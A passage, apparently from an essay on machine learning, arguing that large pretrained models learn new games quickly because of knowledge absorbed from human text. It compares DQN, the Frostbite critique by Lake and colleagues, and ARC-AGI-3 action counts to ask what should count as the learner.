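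These results also support the critics. DQN learned slowly because it began with no knowledge, while the models that learn quickly begin with a great deal. Much of that knowledge came from people, through text that records what generations found out about objects, goals and games. A model trained on this text learns from their experience, as Tessler and colleagues said people do through language. Scores on new games therefore don't show that pixels and points would have been sufficient, given enough practice.

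The Frostbite comparison drew the complaint that it was unfair to DQN because it ignored the human players' earlier experience. The same complaint can now be made on behalf of people, because a count of actions in ARC-AGI-3 leaves out the model's pre-training. Even when all earlier experience is counted, people learn from far less, since nobody reads more than a tiny fraction of what a large model processes in training. But the action count does test what Lake and colleagues asked for, the use of earlier knowledge on an unfamiliar problem.

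The two readings differ mainly in what they count as the learner. If the learner is the architecture and training method, then a generic learner has acquired the knowledge it needed. If the learner is the finished model at the start of a new game, it is no longer generic in the sense DeepMind meant in 2015, because it has already learned a great deal about games.
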